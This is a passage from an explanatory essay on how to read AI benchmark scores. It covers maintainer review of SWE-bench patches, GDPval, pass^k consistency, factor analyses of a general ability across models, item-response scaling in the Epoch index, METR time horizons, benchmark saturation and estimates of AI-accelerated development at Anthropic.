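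The research nonprofit METR compared automated test results with maintainers' judgments in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025. To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. On average, the acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score.

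The models had one attempt and couldn't revise their work after a review, as human programmers normally do, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only a few minutes' work. But a manager who takes a score of 80% to mean that a model can handle four out of five of the company's bug reports would be expecting too much, at least from those models without somebody to review and correct the code.

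### Work samples from 44 occupations

OpenAI tried to avoid the problem of exam questions by testing models on samples of paid work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. The tasks come with the files a professional would have and call for products such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

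The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work was as good as the expert's or better. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the original study, at 47.6%. OpenAI has since reported higher scores for its own models: 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The score is easy to misread because it counts ties as wins for the model. If 20% of comparisons are ties and the model and the expert each win half of the rest, the model scores 60%, although the two are equally good. A score of 83% is well above that, which suggests the professionals often preferred the model's work, but it doesn't mean the model could do 83% of anyone's job.

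GDPval covers the content of professional work much better than an exam does, so it is a more valid test of whether a model can produce a good document from a complete brief. Its main limitation is that the model gets all the relevant files and a clear description of what to produce, then delivers its work once. Employees often have to find out what a client wants, discover that a file is missing, or notice halfway through that the plan won't work. The models in the Oxford study were also good at naming conditions from a complete scenario, but they mentioned a relevant one much less often when a person had to supply the information. GDPval scores don't show how much worse a model's work would be if the request were vague.

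### Getting it right every time

An average score also conceals whether a model succeeds consistently. *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* attempts at a task are correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass^k = p^k.

If a model succeeds on 97% of attempts, it succeeds four times in a row 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time, which is its pass^4. Its pass@4, which requires only one success in four attempts, is above 99.999%. Pass^4 is closer to what matters for a program that runs overnight with nobody to pick out the good attempts. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will fail more often than not on a job of 23 or more steps if every step must be right and nothing corrects errors along the way.

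*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google DeepMind, consists of 544 simple prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four questions correctly on every repeated attempt.

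The top five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Given several tries, they succeeded on every family of four related prompts. When every attempt on all four prompts had to succeed, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between the most lenient and the strictest measure was 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model and 80.1 for the least consistent.

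If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 attempts in a family right (four at each of four questions) only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is 85.8%, so the errors must cluster in certain families, about 19 of the 136 for an average top-five model. Clustering helps users in one respect, because they can learn to avoid a kind of task that a model regularly gets wrong, but they can't learn to avoid errors that may occur anywhere. Pictures account for much of the clustering. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. A model that works only with text would rarely make these errors.

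Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a failure would seem absurd in a model that can do advanced mathematics, a criterion they called "shock value". A model will fail more often on questions chosen this way than on the simple questions people ordinarily ask, so 85.8% is not an estimate of how reliable the best models are in general.

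Even with this selection, the test is still a counterexample to inferring other abilities from exam scores. An adult who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly count coffee mugs, so an examiner can take that skill for granted. Models from 2026 with comparable mathematical results sometimes can't, so the two skills have to be tested separately in a model.

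## Whether different test scores reflect one general ability

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Across a wide range of tests, the average correlation between people's scores on any two is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. AI models' scores also rise and fall together, generally even more closely than people's. A good result on one exam is therefore some evidence about how a model would do on others, and a single figure for its ability may make sense. Researchers disagree about how many abilities this correlation reflects, and the reason for it is still unsettled.

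### From a table of scores to a factor

*Factor analysis* summarizes many correlated scores with a few numbers. These invented results for five models on four tests show how it works:

| Model | Law | Medicine | Algebra | Geometry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 30 | 27 | 25 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 34 | 44 | 52 | 40 |
| C | 46 | 54 | 56 | 44 | 50 |
| D | 66 | 70 | 48 | 56 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 62 | 75 | 73 | 70 |

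Law and medicine have a correlation of 0.91, algebra and geometry 0.89, and the four mixed pairs 0.69 each. The averages in the last column capture most of this pattern. A *factor* is similar to such an average, but the analysis treats it as an unseen quantity behind the scores:

score on a test = loading × factor + remainder,

with every score measured in standard deviations from the test's mean. The *loading* describes how strongly results on that test rise with the factor.

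If a single factor explained the correlations, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. If all four tests had a loading of 0.87, every pair would have a correlation of 0.87² = 0.76. The observed correlations are higher than this for law with medicine and for algebra with geometry, and lower for pairs that combine one test from each group. Model D is better at law and medicine than its average suggests, and model B is better at mathematics. A second factor can describe this difference. The first factor, which accounts for much of the correlation among all the tests, is called a *general factor*.

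A factor's *eigenvalue* measures how much variance it accounts for, with each test contributing one unit to the total. In the example, the first eigenvalue is 3.27 out of a possible 4, or 82% of the total variance, and the second is 0.52, or 13%. Many papers instead report a factor's share of the *common* variance, which excludes variance specific to a single test. That share also depends on how many factors the researcher extracts, and it is always 100% when there is only one.

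### How closely models' scores agree

The largest early study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies with a clustering program, then dropped models that had similar names and the same number of parameters, which left 591. These models had taken 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, according to a summary in *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026). Ilić and Gignac found a general factor and a smaller one that combined subject knowledge with reading and writing.

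The 0.73 doesn't show that ability is more general in models than in people. Correlations tend to be higher in a sample with a wider range of ability, and a public leaderboard can include very weak and very strong models. If psychologists tested children aged 5 to 15 as one group, even vocabulary and running speed would be correlated, because older children do better at both.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found a lower average of 0.56 for 29 models on 27 tasks. They settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and *language modelling*, the ability to predict the next piece of a text. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). A single ability could not easily produce these opposite effects.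 However, predicting the next word of a tweet is quite unlike answering an exam question, so the contrast is weak evidence on whether exams in different subjects measure different abilities. Twenty-nine models is also a very small sample for three factors and 27 tasks, and the solution fitted the data poorly, with 0.70 on a fit index for which researchers usually want at least 0.90.

### Why the number of factors ranges from one to eight

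Two later studies seem to contradict each other. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks, which explains 75% of the total variance. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks.

The two papers used different rules for deciding when to stop adding factors. Even the small table above gives different answers under different rules. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means one factor here. A rule that adds factors until they cover 85% of the total variance would keep two, because the first covers only 82%. Zhu's study of 12 tests, with complete results for 96 model configurations, allows the same comparison with real data:

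| Rule | When a factor counts | Factors in Zhu's data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's rule | Its eigenvalue is above 1 | 1 |
| Parallel analysis | Its eigenvalue beats 95% of those from random numbers | 1 |
| 85% threshold | The factors before it cover less than 85% of the total variance | 2 |
| Bayesian information criterion | It improves the fit by more than a penalty for complexity | 4 |

Zhu did not use the 85% threshold, but the result follows from the published eigenvalues. The first two, 9.53 and 0.91, together account for 87% of the variance in the 12 tests.

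Parallel analysis also depends on the number of models. In a small sample, random numbers can produce a fairly large eigenvalue by chance, so a real factor needs a large eigenvalue to stand out. Zhu's second factor would have needed an eigenvalue of 1.57. With several thousand models, the threshold falls close to 1, so smaller factors can pass.

Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with the 85% threshold to choose eight factors. With six or seven, some of the eight merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten, some were redundant. They don't claim that eight is the only correct number. Removing 30% of the models at random barely changed the factors, which is good evidence that the eight don't depend on a few models. However, the factors for truthful instruction-following and social judgment are weakly defined, since no task's loading on either reaches 0.40.

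Eight factors can also coexist with a general one. Maimon and colleagues assumed that their factors are uncorrelated. If the tests share one strong common element, the analysis has to split it among several factors under this assumption, and none of them looks general. Burnell and colleagues allowed factors to correlate and found a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning.

The number of factors also depends on which tests are included. An analysis can't find a factor for musical ability if none of the tests involve music, and ten similar question-answering tests tend to produce one factor whichever rule is used to count them. The number of abilities language models have can therefore be stated only for a particular set of tests, sample of models and counting rule.

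### The general factor and model size

Ryan Kearns, who co-wrote the review of 445 benchmarks, suspects that the general factor mostly measures model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of short puzzles, such as detecting sarcasm or keeping track of objects that people swap. The average correlation between groups was 0.64, but individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. Parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many factors to keep, kept five. The first accounted for 72% of the common variance, and a curve based on the number of parameters explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor.

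Kearns then estimated how well a model of a given size usually does on each group of puzzles, and looked only at how far each model scored above or below that. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains part of the agreement between tests. Much of the agreement remains, however, and 0.48 is about the average correlation between human mental tests.

His second argument uses a model in which size influences each ability directly. In this model, three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. He concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. But he had also converted the scores to a scale that stretches differences near the bottom and top of each test. A version with this conversion but without model size gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The conversion therefore seems to have broken up the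 dominant factor, with little effect from the adjustment for size. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 91.8%.

Larger models may do better on many tests because their size makes them more able in general. If so, adjusting for size would remove some of the ability the researcher wanted to find. Kearns acknowledges that his data are observational and can't show what causes what.

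### Do tests of paid work measure something else?

Companies choosing a model for office work care whether tests of that work add any information to a general score. Zhu examined this using results collected by Artificial Analysis up to 6 July 2026. A single operator ran all the tests with the same harness, which removes one source of misleading differences. After excluding sparsely tested models, Zhu had 421 *configurations*, each one model at one reasoning setting. Only 96 had results on all 12 tests, and the main findings are based on those.

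Four of the tests imitate paid work or the use of tools: GDPval, which samples professional work; Terminal-Bench v2.1, in which models work through a computer's command line; and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, which test multi-step customer service. The other eight cover science, general knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The work tests correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

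Zhu wrote down four hypotheses before the analysis. The second had two parts, so there are five results:

| Hypothesis | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor carries more than 50% of the common variance | 74.5% | Supported |
| Release date accounts for at least 30% of the differences on that factor, and for less on the others | 50.5% | Supported |
| Adjusting for release date lowers the factor's share by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Failed |
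| After that adjustment, the work tests form a factor of their own | Only one factor remained | Failed |
| Several factors predict the work tests better than one overall score | Slightly smaller errors | Supported |

The first failure is not very informative. Zhu adjusted each test for date by fitting a straight line through its scores over time and analysing the deviations from that line. The first factor's share then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one. Zhu also admits that the 15-point threshold came from a misreading of Kearns's results.

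The verdict depends on a departure from the plan, which called for one row per model, whereas the main analysis used one per configuration. With one row per model, the drop was 24.1 points and would have passed. That version had 89 rows, only seven fewer than the main one, yet the first factor's share before the adjustment was 90.2% instead of 74.5%. The first factor is dominant in both versions, but its share varies too much between them to be quoted to a decimal place.

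The second failure is clearer. After the date adjustment, parallel analysis still kept only one factor, so paid work had no separate factor. Zhu then extracted three factors as an exploration. All four work tests had loadings of at least 0.50 on the same factor, but that factor was not specific to paid work. Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, had a loading of 0.82 on it. A general-knowledge test that penalizes made-up answers had a loading of 0.69, higher than two of the four work tests.

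### How several factors can predict better than one

For the last hypothesis, Zhu hid one test at a time and tried to predict it from the other eleven. The procedure for GDPval, for example, was:

1. Set aside a fifth of the configurations.
2. For the rest, summarize the other eleven scores in two ways: as a plain average and as scores on three factors.
3. Fit one formula that predicts GDPval from the average, and another that predicts it from the three factors.
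4. Apply both formulas to the fifth set aside and compare their errors.
5. Repeat this until every configuration has been in the group set aside.

Across the four work tests, the average accounted for 77% of the differences between configurations, and the three factors accounted for 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. Three of the four tests individually showed a clear gain, but the interval for the fourth, τ²-Bench, included zero.

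This can happen even if the work tests have no factor of their own. Suppose model B's geometry score in the invented table were unknown. Its other three scores average 36, but it did better in algebra than in law or medicine, which suggests a geometry score above 36. The actual score is 52. The second factor helps with this prediction, although Kaiser's rule would exclude it. Zhu's second factor is also weak, with an eigenvalue of 0.91, far below the 1.57 that parallel analysis requires, but a weak pattern can still reduce prediction errors a little.

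Three factors improved the predictions of the other eight tests even more, by 0.048 on average, so the gain isn't specific to paid work. When Zhu hid GDPval, the eleven remaining tests still included the other three work tests, so GDPval may have been easier to predict partly because Terminal-Bench was among them. Hiding all four work tests at once would have been a stricter check, but Zhu didn't do this.

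The result also depends on the type of formula. It holds for the two linear methods Zhu tried. With two methods based on decision trees, three factors did considerably worse than the average, raising the error by 0.18 and 0.23. The linear methods predicted the work tests better overall, which is a reasonable argument for trusting them more, but the plan had not specified which type to use.

The first factor alone accounted for only 11% of the differences on the work tests, compared with 77% for the plain average. This is puzzling because a factor that dominates all 12 tests should behave much like their average. Zhu mentions that the software doesn't determine the first factor firmly on these data, which may be the reason. This doesn't affect the comparison that matters for the hypothesis, which uses the average.

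One overall score gives someone choosing a model most of the available information. Scores on individual tests add a little, which is useful when two models have similar averages and the job clearly resembles one of the tests.

### What a general factor does not establish

A general factor describes how models differ from each other, not what happens inside any of them. Newer and more expensive cars tend to have better brakes, quieter cabins and clearer radios, so a factor analysis of cars would find a general factor of "car quality", even though no single part of the car produces it. Similarly, a language model could use separate processes for law and algebra, and both could improve whenever its developer has more data and computing power.

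An ability that every model lacks, or that every model has, doesn't show up in the analysis, because correlations depend on differences between models. For example, if every model in a sample failed a test of counting coffee mugs, adding that test would not change the general factor. A strong general factor is therefore compatible with gaps in ability that would be astonishing in a person.

A general factor in AI test scores does not imply human-like intelligence. Researchers have reported general factors in dogs, orangutans and deer. Freiesleben notes that even in people, psychologists disagree about whether the general factor corresponds to something real in the mind, though most accept it as a convenient summary of the correlations. The word "general" refers to the breadth of the pattern, not the level of ability, since weak models can show the same pattern as strong ones. Ilić and Gignac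 chose the term "artificial general ability" to avoid calling it intelligence. They leave open whether the scores reflect *achievement* (material the models have learned) more than a capacity to solve new problems.

### Rival explanations for the correlation

The correlation could reflect a real general ability, training methods that the models share, developers aiming at the same tests, or the passage of time. These can all be partly true.

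Time is the easiest explanation to investigate. Almost any two things that improve from year to year will be correlated in a sample that spans several years, and release date accounts for about half of the differences on Zhu's first factor. But later models have more training data and better methods, so adjusting for date removes real progress along with any coincidental correlation. A better comparison would use only models released within the same few weeks. If their scores on different tests were still about as closely correlated, time could not be the main reason. Researchers would have to allow for the narrower range of ability in such a group, which lowers correlations by itself.

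Shared training is harder to rule out. Many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of a few others, and a good starting model gives every model built from it an advantage on every test. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between a coding benchmark and a science benchmark across 34 models from ten companies, so the pattern is not limited to one developer's models. But the scores were mostly self-reported, and rival companies train their models in broadly similar ways. Stronger evidence would come from models with very different training, such as some trained mainly on textbooks and others mainly on computer code. If a model's rank in law still predicted its rank in algebra, shared training would be a less likely explanation.

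Scores could also rise together because developers all work on the same well-known tests. If so, the correlations should be weaker on tests that developers can't see. DeepSeek V4 Pro's large deficit on CAISI's private programming test fits this, but that is one model and one test. Against this, Zhu cites a separate study in which removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of models (rank correlation of 0.998). But developers can prepare for a type of question without training on the questions themselves, and a check for contamination would miss that. A fairer test would be to calculate the general factor from public benchmarks and check how well it predicts the same models' results on new, unpublished tests in several fields.

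Even if the factor passed that test, it might still combine many separate skills that developers improve at the same time. Researchers could learn more from an experiment in which they train several copies of one model identically, except that some get extra mathematics and others get an equal amount of extra law. They would then give all the copies new tests in both subjects and in a third, such as medicine. If extra mathematics also raised the scores in law and medicine, that would be good evidence of an ability that carries over between subjects. If each copy improved only in the subject it received extra training in, the correlation on leaderboards would probably come from developers improving everything at once. Burnell, Ilić and Gignac, Kearns, Maimon and Zhu all analysed scores of existing models and did not run such an experiment.

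## Whether rising scores show rapid progress

The last claim in Illinois Tech's press release was that AI had gone from zero to nearly 76% on part of the bar exam in roughly four years. Announcements of newer models often report steeper rises. But percentage scores are a poor measure of how fast models are improving, because the same improvement in a model can add 23 points to its score on one test and 3 points on another.

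### Steady improvement can look like a leap

*Item response theory* is a statistical model from educational testing that puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, δ is the question's difficulty and e is about 2.718. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%.

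Suppose that a developer's models improve by exactly one unit a year, from −3 to 3. Their scores on three different tests would be:

| Ability | All questions of difficulty 0 | All questions of difficulty 3 | Half of difficulty −3, half of difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 0.2% | 25% |
| −2 | 12% | 0.7% | 37% |
| −1 | 27% | 2% | 45% |
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% | 55% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% | 63% |
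| 3 | 95% | 50% | 75% |

On the first test, the odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) multiply by 2.7 every year. The score jumps from 27% to 73% in two years and then seems to stall, even though the odds keep growing at the same rate. The last step adds only 7 points to the score but cuts the errors by 60%.

Scores on the second test barely rise for three years and then rise sharply. On the third test, progress seems slowest in the middle, where it seemed fastest on the first. The shape of a score curve therefore depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as on the models, and nobody can judge the speed of progress from it without knowing both.

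### Joining tests on one scale

Each test separates models only over a limited range of ability, so tracking progress over several years requires linking several tests. Suppose model A answers 50% of the questions on an old test and 12% on a new one. By the formula, the new test is 2 units harder. After people stop using the old test, model B comes out and gets 50% on the new one. That makes B 2 units better than A, so it would have scored about 88% on the old test.

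CAISI estimates the abilities of 35 AI models and the difficulties of individual questions from 16 benchmarks by finding the values that best fit all the right and wrong answers together. It reports ability on a scale where an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. Claude Opus 4.6 has 999 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, Opus should succeed about 75% of the time.

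Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* works on the same principle but uses models' overall scores on each benchmark. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, the index now covers more than 50 benchmarks. Epoch AI arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

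Both scales assume that one number can describe a model's ability. This is a reasonable approximation because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. But CAISI's formula predicts that Opus 4.6 is more likely than V4 Pro to solve every task, and V4 Pro scored slightly higher on all three mathematics tests. The simple formula also doesn't account for guessing, so it predicts a score near zero for a very weak model even on a four-option test, where random guessing would score about 25%.

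Contamination can do more damage, because an error in one link carries over to every later comparison. Suppose model A scored 50% on the old test only because it had seen some of the questions, and would otherwise have scored 27%. The new test is then only 1 unit harder than the old one. An older model, C, that legitimately scored 50% on the old test would be 1 unit behind B, but the calculation puts it 2 units behind. A's contaminated score therefore doubles the apparent progress from C to B, even though neither of them had seen any questions.

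### The Epoch index since GPT-4

The table shows some of the models that led Epoch AI's index when they came out, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Release | Index | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | set by definition |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
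| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026 with 166 or 167, depending on the edition, and Globaia gives 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models or tests, so old scores change too. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in an earlier edition and 122 in the one Globaia uses. A difference of a few points between editions may therefore come entirely from the recalculation.

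In September 2024, OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The top score has since risen by 14 points a year, while models without this training gained only 6 points a year. Using data up to late 2025, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated that growth was 90% faster afterwards.

The estimated 90% acceleration depends a good deal on GPT-4. GPT-4 was so far ahead of its rivals that the top score rose by only 1.4 points in the following 13 months, and the intervals for that period are several times wider than the gain. If GPT-4 was an unusually early success, it makes progress look too slow in the period after it and too fast in the next one. The *Rosetta Stone* paper described the whole rise as roughly linear. The acceleration is probably real, because reasoning models used a new method as well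 as scoring higher, but its size is much less certain than "90%" suggests.

The public record up to September 2026 shows no second acceleration. The best score rose by 20 points in the roughly 13 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and by 16 or 17 in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 then added about 8 points in two months, which would have taken about seven months at the earlier pace. This jump may partly reflect the recalculation, and one model isn't enough to tell whether the trend has become steeper.

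### FrontierMath Tier 4

The sharpest rise on a single test is on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and 14 months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The first figure comes from the test's original 50 problems and the second from a corrected set of 43, but the corrections can't explain much of the rise. Even if a third of the original problems had been impossible to get right, the early score on the rest would have been only about 7.5%.

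Astra missed one of the 43 problems, for a score of 97.6%. A 95% interval for its accuracy on similar problems runs from about 88% to 99.6%. If the problems are all equally hard, this puts Astra's ability between 2.0 and 5.5 units above the test's difficulty, so the score shows a very large gain but leaves its size uncertain. The test also can't measure any further gain. Epoch AI's next mathematics benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, consists of unsolved research problems, with programs that check proposed solutions.

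Mathematics has also been a strong subject for AI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's index by subject and gives Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167. At 14 points a year, the 6-point gap between Astra's two scores amounts to about five months of progress. Someone who judged AI progress by FrontierMath alone would overestimate its speed in other subjects.

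### METR's measure of task length

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A task's length is the time skilled people need to do it, and most of the tasks are in software engineering. METR then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve like the one above, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of its difficulty. The model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

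For Claude Opus 4.5, a model of November 2025, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At 80% success it was only 27 minutes. These two figures determine the curve:

p = 1/(1 + (t/289)^0.585),

with the task's length t in minutes. By this curve, the model would still complete a third of 16-hour tasks, but for a 95% success rate the tasks would have to be about two minutes long. A horizon of five hours therefore does not mean that a manager could hand the model five hours of work and rely on the result. It also says nothing about how long the model itself takes.

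The horizon has grown exponentially, so researchers describe its growth by its doubling time. METR's original estimate was seven months, which multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year. Globaia gives 129 days for the period since 2023, or a factor of 7 a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, puts recent growth at a factor of 10 a year, compared with about 3 before 2024. In the update itself, METR gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, or a factor of 17 a year. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 11 and an 89-day one by almost 300. These estimates depend heavily on the starting date, and a more recent one leaves fewer models to base them on.

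An exponential rise in task length is consistent with the nearly straight line of the Epoch index. If every doubling of task length corresponds to the same step in ability, an exponential curve on one scale is a straight line on the other, so whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the unit of measurement. Epoch AI reports that METR's measure also sped up, by 40% around October 2024. This gives some support to the claim that progress accelerated during 2024, though the acceleration was smaller than on the index.

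METR's measure can no longer reliably track the best models. The best model had a horizon of about 17 hours in April 2026, and METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. At one doubling every 129 days, the horizon would have passed 50 hours by mid-November, but the current tasks can't show whether it did. They also can't test the forum post's prediction that growth would slow down again in 2026 or 2027, once developers had used up the easy gains from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

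MirrorCode, which METR developed with Epoch AI, contains longer tasks. The model gets a program's documentation and a working copy, but not its source code, and has to write a program that behaves identically. One task that AI has completed involves a program of about 16,000 lines. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI guesses that an experienced engineer would need several weeks to do it without AI, but nobody has timed people on these tasks. The tasks are unusually well specified, because the model can always compare its program with the original.

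### How quickly tests wear out

A test is *saturated* when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be. SWE-bench Verified was nearly saturated by early 2026. According to Amin, the top five coding models were within 1.3 points of each other on it, while their scores on GPQA Diamond spanned 9.1 points.

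Most benchmarks now last only months. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, regards GPQA as one of the better ones. Paid experts wrote its questions and checked each other's work in late 2023, and he thinks it was not really saturated until the winter of 2025. Some of MirrorCode's early tasks were saturated before the benchmark was published, although Adamczewski designed it to be very hard.

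How long a test lasts before models saturate it depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty as well as on how fast models improve, so the shrinking life of tests doesn't necessarily mean that progress is accelerating. In the table of steady improvement, a model needs 6 units of progress to go from 5% to 95% on questions of equal difficulty. On the mixed test it would need more than 10, so that test would last about 75% longer at the same rate of progress. Test-makers also tend to aim just beyond what current models can do, because a test on which every model scores zero for years is of little use. Quickly saturated tests are therefore evidence that models keep improving, but they don't measure how fast.

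### Real gains and inflated ones

There is strong evidence that much of the rise in scores is real. Released models solved the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad problems within days of the contest, and GPT-6 Astra far outscored its predecessor on the non-public ARC-AGI-3 games when both used the same harness. Leaked questions can't easily explain either result.

Many companies have made these gains. Within a year of GPT-5's release, models from nine other developers had scored above it in Epoch AI's table, although a few of the margins were within the uncertainty. A single developer might have tuned its models to the tests, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain the progress of all ten.

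Progress has also been faster than many specialists expected. Globaia reports that in August 2026 even the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for predicting that advanced AI will arrive soon, gave less than a 4% chance to the pace of development that METR reported at Anthropic three months later. However, METR estimated that pace from benchmark scores, so if the scores exaggerate progress, the forecasters were less wrong than this comparison suggests.

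Rising scores may exaggerate progress, partly because the tests are not a random sample of what people want done. Most have short, checkable answers or come with programs that check the work, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Developers can generate a huge number of similar exercises and reward the model for each success. The model gains a real skill this way, but that skill may grow much faster than skills that are hard to score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) presented a new test based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that models struggle to learn from experience. A weakness like this can't lower a model's index score until someone builds a test for it.

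Higher scores can also come from more computing per answer. Amin compared GPT-5.4 at two levels of reasoning effort and found that the higher level raised its science score by 7.8 points relative to the score predicted from its coding score. The switch to reasoning models had a similar effect on a much larger scale, so part of the acceleration in 2024 came from a more expensive way of answering. This is still progress for customers who can afford it, but developers can't keep multiplying the cost of an answer forever.

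Some newer models reportedly score higher while taking less time or costing less. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). These are the developer's own figures, but if they are roughly right, more computing can't fully explain the rising scores.

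The objections therefore cast little doubt on rapid progress in well-specified tasks with checkable results, but they give reason to doubt that the same rate of progress applies to work in general.

### Anthropic's pace of development

If AI is speeding up its own development, the effect should appear first inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling of its pace of development. Two months later, after 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

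METR fitted trends to the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, and found that scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR judges that the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

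The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites Anthropic's September documentation for an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports 1.7 times from a later model's documentation. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes the newest unreleased models. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was one step up in the spring of 2026 and no lasting change in pace.

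That step was Claude Mythos Preview, and it may have been a one-off. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic had moved to a larger and more expensive class of model. If so, growth could slow again. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration as a whole, and guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Globaia says a single jump and a self-reinforcing speed-up fit the current data equally well.

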